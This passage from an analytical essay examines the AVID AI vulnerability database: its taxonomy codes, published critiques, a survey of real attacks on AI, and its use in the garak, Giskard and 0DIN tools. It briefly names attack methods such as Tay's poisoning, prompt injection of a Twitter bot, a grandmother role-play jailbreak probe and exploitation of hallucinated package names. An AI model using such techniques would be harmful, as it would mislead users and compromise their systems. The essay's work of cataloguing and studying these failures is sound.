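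Those numbers do not match the table. The paper describes the scale as starting at zero, but its printed list runs from 1 to 7. The road-sign ratings count from zero, but another example, an attack that disables a car's collision avoidance, is rated level 3, which follows the printed list. Two people using the scheme could easily give the same attack different numbers.

This scale measures how much control the attacker gains, which AVID's effect codes do not. The authors state that it does not measure severity, since disabling collision avoidance may be far worse than taking some control of a car's entertainment system, which they put at level 7.

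The PyTorch case is hard to rate on the scale. Clearly, the phase is development, where Pispa and Halunen place poisoned libraries, and the attack compromised privacy. But the theft did not depend on any model misbehaving, which suggests level 1, while the attacker ran code on other people's machines, which suggests level 7. Accidents are also hard to rate, because most of the scale assumes an attacker. A biased model such as bert-base-uncased does fit the first two steps, since the training phase explicitly includes data that are unrepresentative by mistake. In practice, the proposal admits almost as wide a range of causes as AVID. It mainly replaces a long list of categories with a few general questions.

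### Faulty records and a search for real attacks

Tuovinen and Halunen focused more on AVID's entries than on its categories. The two Finnish papers share an author, Kimmo Halunen, and a funder, Finland's Scientific Advisory Board for Defence, so they are not independent assessments of AVID.

They found faults that are hard to excuse in a reference database. An account of ChatGPT failing to follow constraints on word choice appeared twice, as a vulnerability (AVID-2023-V025) and as a report (AVID-2023-R0001). Another entry, AVID-2022-V003, had placeholder text instead of details. A third, on a contested algorithm for evaluating New York teachers, contained text about a different case. AVID had fewer than 50 entries, while the AI Incident Database covered about 650 incidents. AVID has since added more than 700 reports, but both copies of the ChatGPT entry were still in its list in March 2026.

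None of this shows that the taxonomy is wrong. An editor could correct the teacher-evaluation record without changing any codes. The duplicate suggests that AVID's editors had trouble distinguishing vulnerabilities from reports, and Tuovinen and Halunen note that many supposed vulnerabilities describe only one event. But that distinction is part of the database's design, not the taxonomy, and the effect codes can go on either type of record.

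Some of Tuovinen and Halunen's objections concern what AVID chose to include. They doubt that ChatGPT's trouble with word constraints has much to do with security, and they point out that a deepfake video of Ukraine's president, AVID-2022-V009, is arguably not a failure of AI. Whoever made the video presumably got what they wanted. AVID's scheme is partly responsible for this entry, because its Ethics domain covers falsehoods spread on purpose. The ChatGPT example is less clear. Tuovinen and Halunen themselves warn against ruling out a security risk too confidently, since whether anyone can exploit a failure depends on how people use the system. If a company relied on ChatGPT to keep certain words out of its messages, this failure might matter a great deal.

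They also wanted to know how much harm attacks on AI had actually caused. In November 2023 they searched six databases: AVID, the AI Incident Database, two other collections of AI cases and two general cybersecurity databases. They read every AVID entry and used keywords or filters to narrow down the others. A fully relevant case had to meet four conditions:

- **Incident:** a reliable source reported a real event.
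- **Intrusion:** someone deliberately exploited a weakness.
- **Impact:** the event caused demonstrable harm.
- **Intelligence:** the weakness was in an AI component.

Only six cases met all four conditions. They were the poisoning of Tay, the hijacking of a Twitter bot through prompt injection, the evasion of Facebook's checks on COVID-19 posts, the spread of a suicide video past TikTok's filters, the tax fraud using facial recognition, and the PyTorch attack. Another 27 met three conditions fully and the remaining one partly, and eight lacked enough detail to judge. The two general cybersecurity databases yielded nothing relevant.

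Even six may be too many. Tuovinen and Halunen exclude ordinary software weaknesses in AI systems, and the PyTorch attacker exploited the way an installation program chose between packages with the same name. That could happen to any Python library, and the attack's only connection to AI was what people use PyTorch for.

The low count is weak evidence against AVID's broad scope. The intrusion condition excludes every accident, so the search could not show whether recording accidents is worthwhile. Three of the six cases (Tay, the tax fraud and PyTorch) were in AVID, even though the database is small. Tuovinen and Halunen thought the scale of attacks was probably still small, but they recognised that victims might not report attacks, that reports might be kept elsewhere, and that their keywords might have missed some. Their search is now three years old. ATLAS has added many case studies since,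 but it includes demonstrations as well as real attacks, so its growth doesn't show how much harm attackers have done.

The search does show a practical weakness in AVID's codes. Most of the partly relevant cases were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent, and a Security code does not separate these from attacks that hurt someone. Microsoft's test of its own image classifier and the theft of data from PyTorch users are both Security failures in the effect view, so a researcher who wants only the real attacks still has to read the records.

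## Who uses the categories, and how the 2026 rebuild changed their role

Outside AVID's own database, only the testing tool garak has used the effect codes over the long term. Giskard, which makes a similar tool, used to show AVID's categories in its reports, but its current tags leave them out. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN cites the codes but gets some of the numbers wrong. Most other mentions are catalogue entries and surveys that describe AVID without using it.

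AVID itself has also relied less on the codes since its 2026 rebuild. They are now one labelling scheme among several, and some new reports have no effect code.

### Codes built into garak

garak calls its tests probes. Each probe sends a language model prompts meant to make it fail, and programs called detectors check the answers. A probe is a small piece of Python code, and its developers write its labels into an attribute called `tags`. That is where the bullying probe, `lmrc.Bullying`, carries its E0301 tag.

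The developers' choice of label can still be questionable. One example in AVID's documentation is a probe that checks whether a model will write out the EICAR signature, a harmless string that antivirus programs treat as malware so that people can test them. Its two AVID tags stand for information leak and adversarial example, but neither fits well, because the string is public and the probe does not depend on a doctored input. Model bypass (S0400) would be closer, since the probe tests whether the model produces something it should refuse.

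Users can also group a scan's results by taxonomy. In 2024 they could choose AVID's scheme, or a set of language-model "risk cards", or the Top 10 list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security nonprofit. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), who describe the tool in *garak*, warn that the choice of taxonomy changes the headline results, so users should pick one that suits the system they are testing.

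AVID's tags are still in use. NVIDIA's page for version 0.18.0 of garak, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, lists AVID as a source of the tool's tags, along with OWASP, the EU AI Act and CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weakness types. Users can select from garak's more than 190 probes by tag and group results by taxonomy, but NVIDIA's examples of both use OWASP, which is probably the scheme most users want.

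garak is weak evidence of independent demand for the codes, because the two projects have been close from early on. Majumdar, AVID's founder, is one of the five authors of the 2024 paper. He also announced the link between the projects jointly with garak's creator, as Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, in *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*. AVID needed reports and garak could produce them automatically, so the arrangement suited both sides. Still, garak's developers have kept the tags while adding other schemes, and nothing obliged them to.

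### Giskard's change of tags

Giskard's older scanner tested traditional machine-learning models and language models. According to Giskard's legacy documentation, the scanner's reports showed the relevant AVID categories by default, and a single command could turn a whole scan into AVID reports.

The current scanner uses different tags. Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For* lists tags for the type of threat, the type of mistake, the part of the system at fault and the form of the attack. OWASP's is the only outside scheme among them.

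Giskard does not explain the change, but the new tags are clearly meant to help customers decide what to fix. In Giskard's example, a team with 47 failures groups them by threat and finds that most are prompt injection. The team can then add one defence instead of reading 47 replies.

AVID's codes are less helpful for finding which component failed. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that they have 90 days to dispute a card charge, when the document it was given allows 60. AVID could label this as an accuracy failure (P0204) in deployment (L06). Giskard's component tag would place the fault in the language model, rather than in the program that finds documents for it or in its record of the conversation. AVID's lifecycle stages cannot show this because they divide a project by time, not by component.

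Giskard also has a category for unauthorised financial, medical or legal advice. Such advice may be correct and still get the company into trouble, so AVID's accuracy code would be wrong for it, and no other AVID code obviously fits.

Giskard's design keeps part of AVID's original division. Its "quality" scan largely overlaps with part of AVID's Performance domain, but its "vulnerability" scan combines security and ethics. For instance, its harmful content category includes both stereotypes and multi-turn jailbreaks.

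### 0DIN's borrowed numbers

0DIN is Mozilla's AI security team, and its scanner runs on garak, according to Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* (2026). 0DIN's guide to attacks on language models cites AVID codes and OWASP entries for all six of its security categories, and ATLAS techniques for five of them. 0DIN uses the codes only as references and rates severity by its own categories, from "low" for extracting a system prompt to "severe" for stealing a model's weights.

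AVID's codes have one advantage here. OWASP renumbers its list with each edition, so 0DIN has to cite training-data poisoning as LLM03 for 2023–2024 and LLM04 for 2025, whereas one AVID code covers both. But three of the codes in 0DIN's guide do not exist in AVID's scheme:

| Category | 0DIN's code | AVID's code |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | E0505 | E0301 |
| Deliberative misinformation | E0507 | E0401 |
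| Scaling | P0600 | P0203 |

There is no sign of an older AVID numbering that could explain the mismatch. A 2024 copy of AVID's documentation already lists toxicity as E0301, in the record for the Tay chatbot. AVID also has only four categories each under Ethics and Performance, so no code should begin with E05 or P06.

The last two digits of the Ethics codes may come from someone counting straight down the list of subcategories instead of starting again in each category. Toxicity is the fifth of AVID's eight Ethics subcategories, and deliberative misinformation is the seventh. That would not explain P0600, though. The errors suggest that nobody feeds these codes into software.

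### Listings and surveys

The OECD's catalogue of AI tools includes AVID, but the entry has no use cases, and the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools it lists. The listing is evidence that people know about AVID, but not that they use its categories.

Likewise, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) recommends AVID's records as a source that security platforms could use, but names no platform that uses them. The paper surveys sources that could help defenders learn about attacks on AI.

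Much as Pispa and Halunen did in 2024, Krawczyk and colleagues mistakenly write that AVID does not cover deployment. The AVID record they reproduce as an example has the deployment label, L06. It concerns a model that judged the tone of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. Their count of 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports predates the rebuild and was soon far too low.

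### A narrower scope and a library of taxonomies

In early 2026 AVID narrowed its collection of failures from every kind of AI to general-purpose systems. It now covers generative models with downloadable weights, closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tools and libraries developers use to build on them, and finished applications and agents. Majumdar's reason was that AI had moved from narrow decision-making systems to general-purpose ones, and that many serious failures now happen in the whole system, not just the model.

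Under these rules, the pedestrian death in Arizona and the robot in the fountain would probably not qualify. This weakens one argument for the effect view, because accidents like these most clearly set AVID apart from ATLAS. Harm without an attacker is still within scope, and some failures of general-purpose models show why a single list can be useful. For example, garak has seven probes, each for a different programming language or package store, that check whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. The model's error is unintentional, but an attacker can register the invented name and wait for developers to install the attacker's package. Recording the error and the attack in separate databases would hide this connection.

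The second change was to the taxonomy. AVID used to map every record to the Security, Ethics and Performance (SEP) scheme, which is now the "native" entry in a Taxonomy Library. Users can instead sort records by ATLAS technique, by their own risk framework or by CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

Majumdar argues that no single taxonomy can capture everything that might go wrong with AI. Security teams think in severity scores, policy teams in regulatory categories and engineers in lifecycle stages, so AVID should let each use its own. The original case for the project was nearly the opposite, that these same teams needed one shared set of categories.

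AVID has not entirely given up the old position. On its Taxonomy Library page, it still calls the SEP scheme "a common foundation" for engineering, product and policy teams, and in April 2026 its home page still listed building that taxonomy first among the project's goals. The technical change is also smaller than it sounds, since AVID already let people add their own taxonomies in 2024. The main change is that AVID now puts the evidence first and treats the categories as a way to search it.

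### Where the new reports came from

AVID announced 277 new reports with the rebuild. By 23 March 2026, the numbering for the year had reached R0709, and AVID's list contained 707 reports for 2026, with two numbers missing. Sorted by their titles, they break down as follows:

| Type of report | Number |
|---|---|
| garak tests of language models | 511 |
| Software flaws that already had a CVE identifier | 93 |
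| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN | 66 |
| Other flaws, mostly in coding tools and safety filters | 30 |
| Bias tests run with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute | 7 |

The 511 garak reports cover only six models. Five of the models have 88 reports each, one per probe, and the sixth has 71. Testing a seventh model could therefore add another 88 reports without anyone discovering a new kind of failure.

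Some of the reports do not describe a failure. AVID-2026-R0569, for example, records a test in which a Liquid AI model passed all 32 attempts (AVID, 2026). A passed test is useful to someone choosing a model, but it does not fit AVID's description of a report as a concrete occurrence of a failure. So the number of reports is a poor measure of how often AI goes wrong, and comparing it with the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database would be misleading.

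AVID planned this growth. Early contributors found its long submission form a nuisance, so AVID built software that imports test results, NVD entries and ATLAS case studies. Another program, which AVID calls an agentic workflow, drafts a complete report from a single web address. Majumdar wants the database to fill automatically from open-source testing tools and to pass the results on to developers, with a new release every week or two.

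By 8 May the numbering had reached at least R1537, a report on a flaw in CVAT, a tool for labelling training data. AVID (2026) explains that it included the report because CVAT is part of the supply chain for general-purpose AI. This seems generous, as CVAT is mainly for labelling images and video, and many of its users train narrow vision models. If a tool qualifies because it might contribute to a general-purpose system, the new scope excludes much less software than it first appears to.

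The 93 CVE entries are also a change of direction. AVID set out to record what the existing lists of software flaws left out, but it now copies entries from those lists. Most of the copied entries are ordinary software bugs in AI products, though a developer who builds on language models might well find it convenient to have them in one place.

### Codes on the new records

The effect codes add very little for these software bugs. AVID (2026) describes a flaw in DB-GPT that lets an attacker delete any file on the server, and AVID (2026) describes one in ModelDB that lets an attacker write files anywhere and possibly run code. Both records have the same two AVID labels, S0100 (software vulnerability) and L06.

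The labels from other schemes are more informative. Both records have the CWE number for path traversal, a weakness in which a program accepts a file path that leads outside its permitted folder. The difference in their effects appears in the CVSS severity scores rather than in the effect view. The DB-GPT flaw has a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality, while the ModelDB flaw has a high impact on availability, confidentiality and integrity.

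The codes are more useful for tests of what a model says, where AVID gives no CVSS score or CWE number. AVID (2026) describes a test for sexualised content where one of two detectors flagged one of three answers. The report is filed under E0101 (group fairness), E0301 (toxicity) and P0401 (psychological safety). Three codes are a lot for one flagged answer, but without them someone looking for this type of harm would have only the probe's name to identify the report.

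Some of the garak reports have no codes. The domain and subcategory fields are blank for the test that the Liquid AI model passed 32 times out of 32. They are also blank on a report from AVID (2026) in which the same model failed all ten attempts at a test that uses a role-played grandmother to draw out sensitive information, so a blank field does not mean that the model passed. The probe may have had no AVID tag to pass on, or the tag may have been lost in conversion.

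Both reports do have a lifecycle label, L05 (evaluation). This label marks the stage at which the tester found the result, but it doesn't show whether the cause lies in the model's data, training or safeguards. Five records are too few to show how common these problems are among more than a thousand reports, but anyone who counts failures by effect code should first check how many reports have such a code.

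### The pause on new vulnerabilities

AVID is publishing only reports while the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. It wants to work with practitioners and researchers on a standard definition.

Others have noticed the same gap. The 2024 garak paper called the notion of an AI vulnerability "nebulous". The 2026 RAND report *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, calls for clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into existing vulnerability management systems.

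Despite the pause, AVID's editors or software still have to make these judgements when deciding what belongs in the database, as the CVAT report shows. AVID also loses a way to gather several reports of one failure mode, which vulnerability records provided. garak's bullying probe now has six separate reports, one for each model, and no vulnerability record to connect them. A shared code such as E0301 could partly connect them, but only if AVID fills it in every time.
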